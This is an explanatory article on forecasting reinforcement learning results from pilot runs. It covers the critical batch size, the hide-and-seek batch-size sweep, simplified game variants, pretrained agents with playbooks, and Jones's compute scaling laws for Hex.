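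(average squared error) / |G|² = tr(Σ) / (B × |G|²)

The error is as large as the gradient when B equals

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Noise limits how far each update can usefully move the parameters. A short step along the true gradient improves the objective, but a step that is too long overshoots. Errors in the gradient add a further loss that grows with the square of the step length, so a noisier gradient calls for a shorter step. With the best step length for each batch size,

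progress per update = (largest possible progress) / (1 + noise scale / B)

A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of the largest possible progress. A batch ten times smaller achieves 9%, and one ten times larger 91%. (The exact derivation weights the noise scale by the curvature of the objective, but McCandlish and colleagues found that this usually changes it only by a small factor.)

Over a whole run, these gains and losses add up to a trade-off between the number of updates, or steps, and the number of examples:

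(steps / min steps − 1) × (examples / min examples − 1) = 1

Here "min steps" is the number of updates that the run would need with an enormous batch, and "min examples" is the amount of experience that it would need with a tiny one. Their ratio, min examples / min steps, is the critical batch size, which should roughly equal the noise scale averaged over training. Since the number of examples is the number of steps times B, the trade-off can be split in two:

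steps = min steps × (1 + critical batch size / B)

examples = min examples × (1 + B / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. With half that batch, it needs three times the minimum number of steps but only 1.5 times the minimum number of examples. According to the theory, a smaller batch always requires more steps but never more examples.

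### A trick that works once in a thousand games

Suppose, as an invented example, that the hiders happen to lock the ramps away in one game out of 1,000, and that only these games push the parameters towards the ramp defence. If we treat a batch as a collection of whole games, we get the following numbers.

| Batch size (chunks) | Equivalent number of games | Average number of useful games | Chance of no useful game |
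|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 2,667 | 2.7 | 7% |
| 32,000 | 1,333 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 16,000 | 667 | 0.67 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 333 | 0.33 | 72% |

With a batch of 16,000 chunks, about half of the updates contain no information about the trick. Suppose a useful game contributes a gradient v, every other game contributes nothing, and p is the share of useful games. Then G = pv and tr(Σ) = p(1 − p)|v|², so the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is (1 − p)/p. If one game in 1,000 is useful, that is 999 games, or about 24,000 chunks. It is a coincidence that this lies between the batch sizes that worked and those that failed, because the figure of one in 1,000 is made up.

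In a real run, the other games also add noise. If every game adds random variation as large as v, tr(Σ) is about |v|² and the noise scale rises to roughly 1/p², or a million games. Halving the frequency of the trick would then quadruple the noise scale. Tool use in hide-and-seek probably has this problem, since Baker and colleagues note that only a very specific set of actions increases the reward.

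Even so, four batches of 16,000 contain as many useful games as one batch of 64,000. If each of the four updates is a quarter the size, together they move the parameters about as far as the single large update, and most of the noise cancels. So a small-batch run needs more updates to learn a rare trick, but not more games.

### Four explanations for the stalled runs

By the formulas above, training with a batch of 16,000 should take at most four times as many updates as training with the default of 64,000, and no more episodes. The runs with 16,000 failed, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must have been wrong for hide-and-seek.

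One assumption is that every batch size has its own best learning rate, which controls the length of each step. McCandlish and colleagues searched for the best rate at each batch size. Baker and colleagues list a single rate, 0.0003, and do not mention retuning it for the batch-size sweep. For plain gradient descent, the best rate is proportional to the batch size when the batch is far below the noise scale. For Adam, the optimizer used in hide-and-seek, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best rate grows as the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1.

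If 0.0003 was the best learning rate for the default batch of 64,000 chunks, it was 1.4 to 2 times the best rate for 32,000, 2 to 4 times the best rate for 16,000, and 2.8 to 8 times the best rate for 8,000. In the theory, a step more than twice the best length can make the objective worse, and this limit falls just between the batch sizes that worked and those that failed. The match is suggestive, but the limit was derived for plain gradient descent, and 0.0003 may not have been the best rate for the default batch.

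OpenAI Five provides some indirect support. In smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues successfully trained Dota agents with batches of 122,880 time steps, fewer than the 160,000 in the larger of the two batches that failed in hide-and-seek. Their learning rate was 0.00005, a sixth of the hide-and-seek rate. The comparison is loose because each Dota time step includes the experience of five heroes, and Dota agents also receive rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources.

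A second possible explanation is that the runs ended after too few updates. If the limit was on episodes, as in OpenAI's blog post, a run with a quarter of the batch could make four times as many updates before reaching it, which is enough according to the theory. If the limit was on hours, a batch of 16,000 could have needed up to 136 hours to match what the default did in 34, so the run might have ended too soon. The paper does say that another failed run missed phase 4 "in the allotted time".

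This argument assumes that smaller batches meant more updates per game. Baker and colleagues describe a default setup with a buffer of 320,000 chunks and rounds of 60 updates, but they don't say whether they changed either number in the sweep. If both stayed fixed, the small-batch runs made no extra updates to compensate for the noise. But then the number of episodes needed would probably have risen noticeably as the batch shrank from 128,000 to 32,000 chunks, and it hardly did.

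The theory also assumes a fixed objective, but in self-play the objective changes whenever the opponents do. If noisy updates make the seekers use ramps in some stretches of training but not others, the hiders have reason to defend against ramps only during those stretches, and may lose what they learned in between. The teams also share one network, so a noisy update to the seekers' play can disturb the hiders' play.

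Finally, the agents may have stopped exploring. Errors in successive updates cancel only if later updates can reverse earlier ones, and an agent gets evidence about an action only by trying it. Suppose a few unlucky updates reduce the frequency of the trick in the example from one game in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A batch of 16,000 chunks would then contain a useful game only about once in 15 updates, so the agents would have little evidence from which to relearn the trick. Both OpenAI projects guarded against this with an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that favours varied actions. Berner and colleagues found that the bonus prevents agents from settling too early on an inferior policy. Removing it early in training slowed the Dota agents' learning but did not completely stop it.

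The published sweep doesn't distinguish between most of these explanations. A run that never reaches phase 4 yields no measurement, so a learning rate that is too high, unstable opponents and lost exploration would all look the same. The sweep is evidence against a simple shortage of experience, if the small-batch runs were allowed at least as many episodes as the default needed. Fairly simple experiments could distinguish between the remaining explanations.

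| Explanation | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Repeat the 16,000-chunk run with a half and a quarter of the rate |
| Too few updates | Continue the same run for several times as many episodes |
| Changing opponents | Train hiders with small batches against fixed seekers that use ramps |
| Lost exploration | Record how varied the agents' actions are, and try a larger entropy bonus |

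Another comparison by Baker and colleagues suggests that noise from a source other than batch size can also block the ramp defence. They trained agents with a critic that received only the agents' own observations instead of information about the whole arena. On the same compute budget, these agents never got past using ramps. A critic with less information estimates future reward less accurately, which makes the gradient noisier. But some of its errors may also be systematic, and a larger batch would not average those out.

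### Do better players need larger batches?

McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to rise during training because the true gradient shrinks as an agent makes the easy improvements, while the variation between examples stays about as large. They tested this on Atari games, on a Dota duel between two heroes in part of the map (1v1), and on the full Dota game between teams of five (5v5). The table gives batch sizes in single frames or observations.

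| Game | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average | Critical batch size, early | Critical batch size, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota 1v1 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota 5v5 | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | not measured | over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The two Dota games began with the same noise scale, but its average over the whole run was 80 times higher in 5v5 than in 1v1. Measuring it only at the start of a pilot run would have given no sign that the team game needed much larger batches. The table also shows that the theory is rough, since the later critical batch size in 1v1 was ten times the average noise scale, although the two should be about equal. The critical batch size listed for 5v5 is the batch size the Dota team was using, not a measured value.

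Berner and colleagues tested the effect of batch size in runs that covered about the first week of training. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo on which a random player scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. Increasing the batch from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps cut the number of updates agents needed to reach a rating of 175 by a factor of about 2.5. The gain was smaller at a rating of 100, which fits the idea that better players benefit more from large batches.

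Because the larger batch was eight times the size, reaching 175 with it still took about 3.2 times as much experience. Putting these numbers into the trade-off formula gives a critical batch size of roughly 270,000 time steps at that level. This is a crude estimate, because the team did not retune the learning rate and lacked the resources to repeat every run. OpenAI Five eventually passed 250, and Berner and colleagues call the results inconclusive for most of its training. The experiment shows that small batches slow training more as skill rises, but it does not show that they make later skills unreachable, since the agents with the smaller batch also reached 175.

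For hide-and-seek, the theory suggests that a batch is most likely to be too small during a long plateau. By then the agents have learned nearly all they can from the current strategies, so the true gradient is small, and noise from the other games can obscure the signal from the few that favor a new strategy. This remains a conjecture because nobody measured the noise scale during the 270 million episodes before box surfing.

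A pilot run can measure the noise scale without using a large batch. McCandlish and colleagues found that well-tuned runs with different batch sizes have similar noise scales at the same level of performance. A small, unfinished run can therefore give a rough estimate of the largest useful batch, but only for the level it has reached. For example, a hide-and-seek run stuck at ramp use could not provide a measurement of the noise scale during the box-surfing phase.

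### Where the critical batch size is a poor guide

The theory does worse with value-based methods, which learn to estimate the future reward of each action and train repeatedly on stored experience. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) estimated the critical batch size for simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, and found that it correlated only weakly with the batch size that worked best.

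The best batch size depended instead on how many updates the program made for each new time step. On these tasks, doubling that number reduced the best batch size by about 28%. Rybkin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because with larger batches and more frequent updates the network trains on the same stored examples more often and fits them too closely.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that small networks quickly lose accuracy as the batch size increases, but large ones do not. A developer who does a pilot run with a small network could therefore decide to avoid large batches in the full run, where they would be useful.

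These results show that a rule for choosing the batch size may fail when the algorithm changes. They do not bear directly on hide-and-seek or OpenAI Five, because both used Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the action probabilities themselves and relies on recent experience.

### A scaling law for the best batch size

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for the best batch size by trial instead of deriving it from the noise scale. They used a policy-gradient method called A2C on two single-agent games, the space shooter Starpilot and Craftax, in which the agent fights enemies and explores dungeons. For each of seven compute budgets between 10^14 and 10^17 FLOPs, they tried seven batch sizes and seven learning rates on networks of four sizes. The best batch size grew with compute:

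Starpilot: best batch size ∝ compute^0.39

Craftax: best batch size ∝ compute^0.26

The best batch size grew with compute to the power of 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax, so with 100 times the compute, it is about 6 times as large in Starpilot and 3.3 times as large in Craftax. The best learning rate stayed roughly constant. To test the method, Zheng and colleagues fitted the laws to budgets up to 10^16 FLOPs and used them to choose settings for 10^17. Those settings scored 32.02 in Starpilot and 63.46 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.76 for the best settings in the search.

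Under the same laws, a pilot run should use a smaller batch. If 64,000 chunks is right for the full hide-and-seek run, a pilot with a hundredth of the compute should use about 11,000 by the Starpilot exponent or 19,000 by the Craftax one. Both are well below 32,000, the smallest batch with which agents reached the ramp defence. With the same network, the pilot would also last only about 5 million episodes, too short even for the hiders to start building shelters.

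These exponents may not apply to self-play, because neither Starpilot nor Craftax has opponents that learn. Also, the best batch size in these laws is the one that gives the highest score for a fixed budget. A batch size that is best for a short run can therefore be too small for the agents to discover a strategy that would appear only in a longer run.

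## Simpler worlds, changed rules and pretrained agents as pilot runs

A pilot run can save computation by simplifying the game instead of reducing the batch size. In the appendix to the hide-and-seek paper, Baker and colleagues describe several simplified or altered versions of their game. The agents went through all six phases in some versions, but in others they stopped at the second, third or fourth phase, or learned something that doesn't appear in any phase of the full game.

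### Removing variety from the arena

In the main experiment, the team sizes, boxes, walls and starting positions changed from game to game. Baker and colleagues removed this variety step by step while holding the batch size constant.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
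| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

The agents found fewer strategies when they trained on a narrower range of games. One possible reason is that random arenas include some easy ones. If a room has a single doorway with a box beside it, a hider can make a shelter with one push and later adapt the method to harder layouts.

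One-hider, one-seeker games with random walls would have been an excellent pilot, since they produced all six phases even when the number and shapes of the boxes never changed. They should also take less compute, because each game has two agents instead of up to six.

Removing the walls made the forecast much worse. Teams of one to three still reached the ramp defence but not box surfing, so this pilot would have supported the researchers' mistaken belief that the ramp defence was the last phase. With one agent per team, the pilot would have correctly forecast running and chasing but been wrong about what came next, because the hiders learned to run away and use boxes as movable shields, which is not one of the six phases of the full game. A pilot's strategies are much weaker evidence about the full run if the game has changed.

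Team size made no difference in arenas with walls, but in arenas without walls it determined whether four phases appeared or two. A developer who tested team size only in walled arenas would have concluded that smaller teams always save resources without changing the results.

In the simplest version, agents and objects always started in the same places. Baker and colleagues do not mention movable shields in this version, so its two phases were presumably chasing and ordinary shelters. Hiders may have built ordinary shelters because they could memorise one construction and repeat it. If the second phase was shelter building, the simplest game predicted phase 2 better than two more varied games did, and a pilot does not become steadily more accurate as it gets closer to the full game.

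### A fixed room and a restricted critic

Baker and colleagues also built a much simpler arena, called the quadrant, to illustrate the agents' behaviour. It has one room in a corner, with one or two doors whose positions vary. Two boxes start inside the room, one ramp starts inside or outside it, and the seekers always start outside. Agents can lock boxes but not ramps.

The agents went through four phases in the same order as in the full game. Hiders learned to close the doors with the boxes, seekers learned to climb over the room's wall with the ramp, and hiders learned to take the ramp away. The hiders couldn't lock the ramp, so they pulled it into the room before closing the doors. A researcher could have predicted from the quadrant that hiders in the full game would defend against ramps, but not how they would do it.

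In the full game, seekers could still climb the locked ramps, and used them to get onto boxes. In the quadrant, hiders who defend successfully leave the ramp and both boxes in the room or its doorways, so the seekers have nothing to climb or ride. Box surfing was probably impossible there however long the agents trained. Simplifying the world can therefore rule out a phase that a small batch or a short run may only delay.

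The agents whose critic received only their own observations played the full game but stopped at phase 3. A developer using their run as a pilot would have seen shelters and ramp use, but not the ramp defence, which appeared 10 million episodes later in the full run. Developers whose simulators don't expose the full state of the game would have to train agents this way.

Changing the design of the networks did less harm. The standard design uses attention, which lets a network relate each object in the arena to the others. A simpler design with about the same number of parameters pooled the information about all the objects instead. Agents with the simpler networks needed more episodes to reach the ramp defence but slightly less time, so they would have made a good pilot for the first four phases.

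Developers can also train agents in a small world and then move them to a larger one. Baker and colleagues put trained agents in arenas with four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps, more than they had trained with. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, so the old strategies still worked fairly well. But the agents did no further learning, so the test cannot show which strategies they would have invented if they had trained in the larger arenas from the start.

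### Small changes to the rules

Baker and colleagues also added food to the game, which hiders could eat only while all of them were out of the seekers' sight. In one version, five pellets lay close together in the centre of the arena. The agents went through the first four phases, and the hiders built their shelters around the food. The amount the hiders ate fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders learned to build shelters, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against the ramps.

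In a second version, three hiders played against two seekers in an empty area. Each pellet disappeared when a hider reached it, and a new one appeared somewhere else in a central square. To eat safely, the hiders needed a shelter that enclosed the whole square.

| Side of the food square (share of the arena's side) | Training needed (billion samples) | What the hiders built |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 15 | a shelter around the whole square |
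| 1/5 | 45 | a shelter around the whole square |
| 1/4 | never learned | a small shelter for themselves, ignoring the food |

Lengthening the side by 20%, from 1/6 to 1/5, tripled the training that the hiders needed. If training grows as a power of the side length, these two results imply about 170 billion samples for a side of 1/4. A developer who paid for a longer run based on this forecast might still have got the wrong strategy, because the hiders settled on protecting themselves.

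In a third version, the rewards depended only on food. The seekers gained 3 points for each of 50 pellets they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion samples, the hiders learned to use the preparation period, when the seekers cannot move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and then quickly fetched a box, without blocking the others' way out.

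This surprised the researchers. Seekers also stand still during the preparation period of the ordinary game, but none of its six phases involves trapping them. Agents could apparently have used the trick there too, but they found it only under a different reward.

Another rule in the same game affected timing much more than strategy. Hiders lost a point for standing too close to the outer wall after the preparation period. Without this penalty, they learned the trap with half the standard amount of training, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, they needed twice the standard amount, and they learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box. Training time therefore varied by a factor of four, but the hiders kept the same basic plan. A slightly larger food square, by contrast, made them abandon their plan. It would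 have been hard to guess in advance which change would matter more.

An agent's physical abilities can also change its strategy. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a hider for 8 million steps against a seeker that followed a fixed script, so this was not self-play. At the standard speed, the hider learned to turn away from the seeker and run. At half that speed, it more often stayed behind an obstacle, where neither could see the other. A hider that could accelerate, and that received an extra reward for staying out of sight, learned to watch the seeker from behind. Slowing the hider clearly changed its strategy, although the slow hider avoided capture in only 1% of test games.

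Developers often change the rules because a pilot run has exposed a fault. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the first builds of the hide-and-seek world had no boundaries, so agents could go anywhere. After the developers fixed this, the agents kept finding faults in the physics simulator. Pilot runs are useful for finding such faults, but every repair changes the game, so a strategy forecast made before it may no longer hold.

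### Low-budget repetitions

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) reports that its hiders learned to build shelters far sooner than OpenAI's, and with a much smaller batch. It compares a batch of 3,072 with OpenAI's 64,000, and 2.3 million steps with OpenAI's 25 million, but both comparisons mix units. OpenAI counts its batch in chunks of 10 time steps, so if the 3,072 are single steps, the new batch was about 208 times smaller, not 20. OpenAI's 25 million are episodes of 240 steps, or 6 billion steps, so the shelters appeared after about 2,600 times less experience.

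A gap that large suggests that the task was easier. The agents could fly, and the hiders trained through four levels of increasing difficulty, over more than 18 million steps in total. They had one movable object for each door or window and received a reward for every opening they closed, so they were in effect rewarded for building a shelter. In a comparison run of 3.3 million steps without the graded levels, the hiders learned only to run away.

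These agents reached phase 2 at most. Kamal and colleagues also credit them with ramp use, because the seekers learned to fly in through the windows, but the arena contained no ramps. Their results therefore don't conflict with OpenAI's batch-size sweep, which concerned the ramp defence. Someone who had never heard of shelters couldn't have used the run to predict them either, because the designers had to think of the strategy before they could reward it. The run was more informative about behaviour that nobody had rewarded. Some seekers passed through walls after high-speed collisions, and hiders tended to stay in corners to avoid the penalty for being hit.

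A faster simulator can shorten a run without simplifying the game. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rewrote hide-and-seek for Madrona, a system that simulates many copies of a game at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Their version runs at more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single GPU. At that speed, simulating the 31.7 billion steps that OpenAI's default setup needed to reach the ramp defence would take less than five hours, and simulating the whole experiment of nearly 500 million episodes would take about 17 hours. Choosing the agents' actions and updating their networks would take additional time. These speed figures do not show which phases agents would reach in the new version.

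Rewriting a game could also remove a phase by accident. Madrona computes its own physics, while Baker and colleagues used the MuJoCo physics engine. A programmer who reproduced only the intended rules might leave out the force that lets agents move themselves while off the ground, and so make box surfing impossible without noticing.

### A pretrained agent with a notebook

In *AgentGarten*, published in October 2026, the hider and the seeker are both GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that already has broad knowledge, rather than agents trained from scratch. The hider arranges the objects and then hands control to the seeker. Each player sees only first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each player separately reviews what happened and adds written lessons to its own playbook. The layouts vary, and the players carry lessons from one round to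 the next only through these playbooks.

In *AgentGarten*, the hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). These behaviours correspond to phases 2 and 3, which took about 25 million and 100 million games in 2019. When a jump fell short, one seeker moved its ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The paper describes no ramp defence, no box surfing and no strategy beyond those the 2019 agents found.

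*AgentGarten* acknowledges that the game counts do not measure how fast the two kinds of agent learn. The 2019 agents began with random parameters and had to discover that ramps are useful for climbing. GPT-6 Astra already had this knowledge and had to learn to apply it using camera images.

Such a run probably can't forecast what agents trained from scratch would find. The hide-and-seek results have been public since 2019, and GPT-6 Astra's training data very likely included descriptions of them. The agents may therefore have recalled the shelters and ramps from those descriptions rather than discovering them through play.

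Simple recall doesn't fully explain the results, because an agent that remembered the paper would also know about locking ramps and riding boxes. It might not be able to perform those tricks, though, since the seekers needed up to ten rounds to use a ramp successfully. General knowledge could also explain the results without any memory of the paper, because many people who had never heard of the experiment would suggest barricading a doorway or climbing over a wall.

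In this respect, the pretrained agent resembles a human designer who forecasts by reasoning about the game. It would be most useful if it could find strategies that designers miss, like box surfing, but so far there is no sign of this in hide-and-seek. It has an advantage over the designer because it plays the game and can stumble on faults in the physics, although it has few chances to do so in 50 games.

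A fair test would need a game with no published results. Researchers could record the strategies that a pretrained agent finds in it before training agents from scratch. They could also alter hide-and-seek so that a famous strategy stops working, for example by making the walls too high to cross with a ramp. If the pretrained seekers still fetched ramps, they would probably be relying on memory.

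Pretrained agents can also seem to stop improving just before they make progress. In another *AgentGarten* world, an agent drove a wheel loader and had to clear two rocks, deliver one to a bunker and park. Its scores in four successive rounds were 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100. After three rounds, it would have seemed able to clear the rocks but do nothing more. Each score comes from a single game, so some of the jump may be luck.

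### Testing agents from each phase

A developer could perhaps forecast the next phase by testing the current agents for the abilities that phase requires. Baker and colleagues saved a policy from each of the six phases and tried it on five single-agent tasks. In the counting task, they left the policy unchanged and trained a small classifier to read the answer from its memory. In the other four, they continued training the policy.

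| Task | What the agent must do | How results changed with phase |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | find a box in a set of rooms, lock it and return to the start | improved at every phase; phase 6 was 20% better than phase 1 |
| Sequential Lock | lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | generally improved |
| Object Counting | remember how many of six boxes moved left or right behind a wall | very good at phase 1, then worse |
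| Construction from Blueprint | place boxes on marked sites | little relation to phase |
| Shelter Construction | build a shelter around a cylinder | little relation to phase |

The Lock and Return score rose between phase 4 and phase 5, so the researchers might have used it during the long wait for box surfing to tell that the agents were still learning something. But they couldn't have predicted from a better memory for places that seekers would soon ride on boxes. The counting score would have been misleading, because it dropped after phase 1 while the agents' strategies became more sophisticated.

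The two construction tasks, which look the most relevant to tool use, were no better as indicators. The policy from phase 1, before any tool use, did about as well on Shelter Construction as policies from after hiders had learned to build shelters. In a separate comparison, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned this task slightly more slowly than agents that started with random parameters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are entangled in the network and so are hard to reuse in a new task. If scores on this task don't distinguish agents that already build shelters from those that don't, they are unlikely to predict a skill that agents have yet to learn.

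## How playing strength scales with compute in Hex and similar games

The simplified versions of hide-and-seek changed the game as well as shrinking it. For example, removing the walls changed which strategies worked. The board game Hex is a cleaner test because its board can be any size without changing the rules. Jones trained AlphaZero agents on seven board sizes and found that one formula relates their strength to compute across all seven. The formula can predict how well agents from a larger run will play, but not which strategies they will use.

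### Why Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Each player has two opposite sides of the board and wins by connecting them with an unbroken chain of stones. Stones never move once placed. Draws are impossible because the only way to block an opponent permanently is to complete your own chain.

Jones chose Hex because the board size is easy to vary and the rules are simple enough to run very fast on a graphics processor. The game is still hard to play well, and computers did not surpass human players on large boards until 2020.

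The program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones stopped at that size and set MoHex's rating to zero. The first player can always force a win, and human players usually correct for this with the pie rule, which lets the second player swap sides after the first move. Jones instead had the agents in each pairing swap colours halfway through their games, so two perfect players would each win half, as their equal ratings predict.

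### Training and rating the agents

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Runs differed in network depth, network width and length of training, which together determined how much compute each run used.

Jones saved snapshots of the agents during training, at intervals that grew exponentially with compute. Each of the 2,800 snapshots played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board, about 700 million games in all. The best agents also played 128 games against MoHex and won about half, so they were playing almost perfectly. Training took about 500 GPU-hours and the rating games another 100.

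Jones kept most other settings the same in every run. The learning rate was 0.001, the search examined 64 positions per move, and the batch size was about 32,000 samples.

Small runs in Hex had a smaller network, a smaller board or less training, but every run used the same full-sized batch. The Hex results therefore can't contradict the hide-and-seek sweep. The study doesn't show whether Hex agents trained with a batch of 1,000 would have followed the same curve more slowly or stopped partway up it.

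### A floor, a slope and a ceiling

In each training run, the agent's rating followed a rough S-curve, staying near that of random play before rising and then levelling off. Small networks levelled off well below perfect play, so extending the curve of a single small run would poorly predict a large network's rating. Jones instead used the compute frontier, the best rating that any agent achieved with a given amount of compute.

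On every board, the frontier had a flat section at random play, a steady rise, and another flat section at perfect play. Jones fitted all seven boards at once with five coefficients. If n is the number of cells along one side of the board and C is the training compute in FLOPs, the fit is

floor = 570 − 270 × n

slope line = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

rating = slope line, but never below the floor or above 0

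For example, the formula gives an agent trained on the 9 × 9 board with 10^15 FLOPs a rating of −620, or an expected score of about 3% against a perfect player. With 10^16 FLOPs, the rating rises to −110 and the expected score to 35%, not far from the 50% that a perfect player would score.

The coefficient 510 means that ten times the compute adds 510 Elo points, which Jones rounds to 500. Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of their games. Jones gives this figure as two thirds, but by the formula an agent needs only about 1.7 times its opponent's compute to win two thirds of their games.

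When the board grows by one row and one column, the slope line drops by 430 points at every level of compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds 510 points, so perfect play takes about seven times as much compute (10^(430/510) ≈ 7) for each step in board size. The table shows the compute at which the slope line reaches zero. These amounts could be off by a factor of two because the published coefficients are rounded.

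| Board | Largest network (layers × neurons) | Compute for perfect play, from the formula (FLOPs) | Most compute allowed in a run (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4 × 2 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 × 16 | 1.0 × 10^12 | 10^13 |
| 5 × 5 | 8 × 16 | 7.0 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 6 × 6 | 8 × 128 | 4.9 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 7 × 7 | 8 × 512 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 10^16 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 × 512 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^16 |
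| 9 × 9 | 8 × 1,024 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 10^17 |

The floor is less trustworthy because the published figures for it disagree. According to the fitted coefficient, the gap between random and perfect play widens by 270 points with each step in board size, but Jones's text gives 500. In the text, the compute needed to improve on random play also grows by a factor of 4 per step, whereas the coefficients imply about 2. The text's figures are also inconsistent with each other. If the floor fell by 500 points per step and the slope line by only 430, agents on larger boards would need slightly less compute to improve on random play, rather than four times as much.

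The figure of 270 is probably correct. At 500 points per step, random play on the 9 × 9 board would be rated 3,000 points below random play on the 3 × 3 board, but the rating axis in Jones's graphs goes down only to about −2,000. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 510 points per tenfold compute or the factor of 7, since both come from the slope line alone.

If 270 is right, going from random to perfect play takes about a 3-fold increase in compute on the 3 × 3 board and a more than 4,000-fold increase on the 9 × 9 board. The smallest boards therefore provide very little evidence about the slope, and one would want results from several larger boards before trusting a forecast.

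### Forecasting larger boards from smaller ones

Jones tested the formula's forecasts by fitting it only to boards up to a certain size and comparing its predictions with the frontiers on the larger boards. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), this regularity lets researchers choose a compute budget for a desired level of play before training.

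Reaching perfect play on a 7 × 7 board takes only about 1/49 of the compute needed on a 9 × 9 board. But forecasting from small boards requires many pilot runs, because the frontier consists of the best agents from networks of many sizes. Jones's fastest 9 × 9 agent came close to perfect play in about three hours on one GPU. The whole study used 500 GPU-hours of training, which would be far too much just to predict the result of a three-hour run.

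The method would be useful on larger boards. If the factor of 7 continued to hold and the same GPU ran as efficiently, reaching perfect play would take about six days of training on an 11 × 11 board and nearly 300 days on a 13 × 13 board. Checking those forecasts would be difficult, because MoHex does not play perfectly on boards that large.

Jones also did not report a separate test of whether the lower part of a curve predicts the upper part on the same board. The fits used the complete curve for each small board, from random play to perfect play, to predict the complete curve for a larger one. A developer with a single game of fixed size would have only the lower part of one curve and would need to extend it upwards. The straight slope suggests that this would work in Hex.

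### Trading training for search

AlphaZero can also use compute after training, by searching more positions before each move. Jones took snapshots trained on the 9 × 9 board and varied their search from 1 position to 512. Larger searches made them substantially stronger, and the amounts of training and search needed for a given rating followed a simple rule, which Jones writes as

log10(search compute) = −1.2 × log10(training compute) + 0.004 × rating + 29

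To reach a rating of −500, an agent trained with 10^15 FLOPs needs about 10^9 FLOPs of search, while an agent trained with 10^16 FLOPs needs only about 6 × 10^7. Ten times more training compute therefore reduces the search needed by a factor of about 15, until the search covers only a single position and can't be reduced further.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, but found the two nearly interchangeable. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that could arise.

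The rule seems to conflict with the frontier formula. With search compute held fixed, the rule implies that ten times more training compute adds 1.2/0.004 = 300 points, while the frontier formula gives 510. The likely reason is that the frontier agents all searched 64 positions, and examining a position takes more compute with a larger network. As training compute grew along the frontier, the best networks became larger, so search compute grew too. A strength forecast therefore needs to specify whether the number of positions searched or the search compute is held fixed.

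Each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve as the search grew, eventually levelling off. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case in which a rating with no theoretical upper limit stops rising in practice. Hex does have a limit, at perfect play, but weak snapshots levelled off below it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to Jones's results for a network with two layers of 128 neurons and accurately extrapolated the network's rating to larger searches.

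People have since applied the exchange rate to language models. *How well does RL scale*, an essay from October 2025, cites Jones for the estimate that 100 times more training is worth roughly 1,000 times more computation when the model is used. Jones's formula gives 10^2.4, or about 250. The essay also cites a separate estimate by the research group Epoch AI, but the Hex result supports only the figure of 250, and only for small networks playing a board game.

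A lightly trained agent with a large search and a heavily trained agent with almost no search can have the same rating. Jones compared only the agents' results, which can't show whether they also played in the same way. If they did, a developer could give a pilot agent extra search to preview the strategies of a larger run, but otherwise the preview would be misleading.

### No sudden jumps, and no record of strategies

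Jones found that strength changed smoothly with compute and with board size, after starting the experiments unsure whether it would. A sudden jump at some level of compute might have meant that the agents had discovered a key insight, and a jump at some board size might have meant that the game had become complex enough for a new insight to exist, but neither kind of jump appeared.

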